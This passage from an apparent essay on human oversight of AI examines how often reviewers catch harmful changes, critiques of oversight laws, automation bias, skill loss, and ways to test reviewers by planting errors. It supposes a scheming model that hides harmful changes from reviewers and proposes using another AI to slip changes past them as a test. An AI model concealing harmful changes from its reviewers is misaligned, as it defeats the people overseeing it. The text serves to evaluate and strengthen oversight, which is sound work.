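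A calculation shows why the missing details matter. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of the harmful changes a model attempts, and the developer shuts the model down the first time they catch one. The model then has a 10 percent chance of getting a harmful change through. If reviewers are so impressed by its successor that they catch only 80 percent, the chance doubles to 20 percent. Suppose instead that the developer corrects each change that reviewers catch and keeps using the model. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent with the better reviewers and 89 percent with the worse ones. A safety case that relies on human review has to state what share of harmful changes reviewers catch and what the developer does after each catch.

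### Better oversight, or less reliance on it?

Some researchers want to keep oversight requirements and make them more demanding. Gaube and colleagues offer a template in which an organisation records who oversees a system, what information they receive and what powers they have. They acknowledge that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. When they applied the template to hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other, which is also a risk with the two-person rule for facial recognition. Passi and Singh would give deployers the right to audit AI agents and see records relevant to an incident. These measures can expose gaps in a plan, but a carefully completed template doesn't show that the people it names catch errors.

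Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and related documents that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably do what these policies require. He argues that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then expect the same staff to correct it. He thinks the policies also do harm, because they make flawed systems seem safe to use and shift the blame to the person who signs off.

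Green's example of misplaced blame is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective because they chose to put such a system into use.

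Green's argument is strongest for predictions such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where a reviewer sees a score and has little to check it against. His claim that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one goes too far if he means it to cover AI output in general. For example, a physician can find a line in a biopsy report that contradicts a diagnosis she could never have made herself. Green's evidence also predates today's systems, though some of the practical problems remain. He told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's summary, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

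Green does not want to let algorithms run unsupervised. Like the first group, he wants evidence that a system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, but he would bar an agency from using the system until it had published that evidence and then obtained public approval. He also warns that good oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose, and testing reviewers would not answer that objection. Himmelreich agrees that people oversee AI badly, but concludes that they should commit to deferring to it.

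*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article, attributes the problem to lost skill. People learn to judge work by doing it, and they get less practice as AI takes over more of the work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may get worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. On this view, a better system weakens people's ability to oversee it even if nobody is in awe of it. The article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot, and rules requiring overseers to show they can override a system.

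The mechanism is plausible, but the article does not measure any loss of skill, and its lawyer is hypothetical. Go professionals made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, though they kept playing their own games, the kind of practice the article recommends. The article's test of good oversight is whether the person could still do the job without the AI. That is too strict when the system outperforms everyone. A physician who solves a third of the hardest cases could not reach the system's level with any amount of practice, but practice might still preserve the knowledge she needs to notice a contradiction.

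### Evidence that a regulator or developer could demand

Better measurements of human reviewers would help all of these critics, whatever their disagreements. Laux and Ruschemeier say the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers to find this too costly to require for every high-risk system. A regulator could start by requiring tests for systems whose errors can kill or imprison people, and a developer could run them for any safety case that depends on human review.

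| Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch serious errors | Catch rates and false alarms for the actual reviewers, with their normal workload |
| Admiration for the system doesn't impair them | Similar results when they review the same outputs under a modest and an impressive description of the system |
| Their objections have an effect | Records of what happened after each objection, and how quickly |
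| They keep their skills | Repeated tests on cases they handle without AI |
| The results still hold after an upgrade | A new test with each major version |

Planting errors in the cases can show how often reviewers catch them, and a modest claim needs only a small sample. If reviewers caught only 90 percent of errors, they would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching 29 in a row, so a run of 29 is fairly good evidence that they catch more than 90 percent of errors like those in the test. Similar evidence that they catch more than 99 percent would require a run of 299. A department that handles 100 cases a week and plants an error in one of every 20 would need more than a year to test that many. A regulator should be sceptical of a safety plan that needs near-perfect reviewers, because hardly anyone could collect the evidence for it.

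Someone other than the provider should choose the errors, since a provider that wants to pass has a reason to pick easy ones. Ordinary mistakes would be too easy a test for a safety case about scheming, because a scheming model would try to hide what it was doing. A developer could instead have another AI try to slip harmful but contained changes past the reviewers. The catch rate would apply only to models about as good at concealment as the one used in the test, so the developer would have to repeat the test before relying on the same reviewers to oversee a model that was better at concealment.
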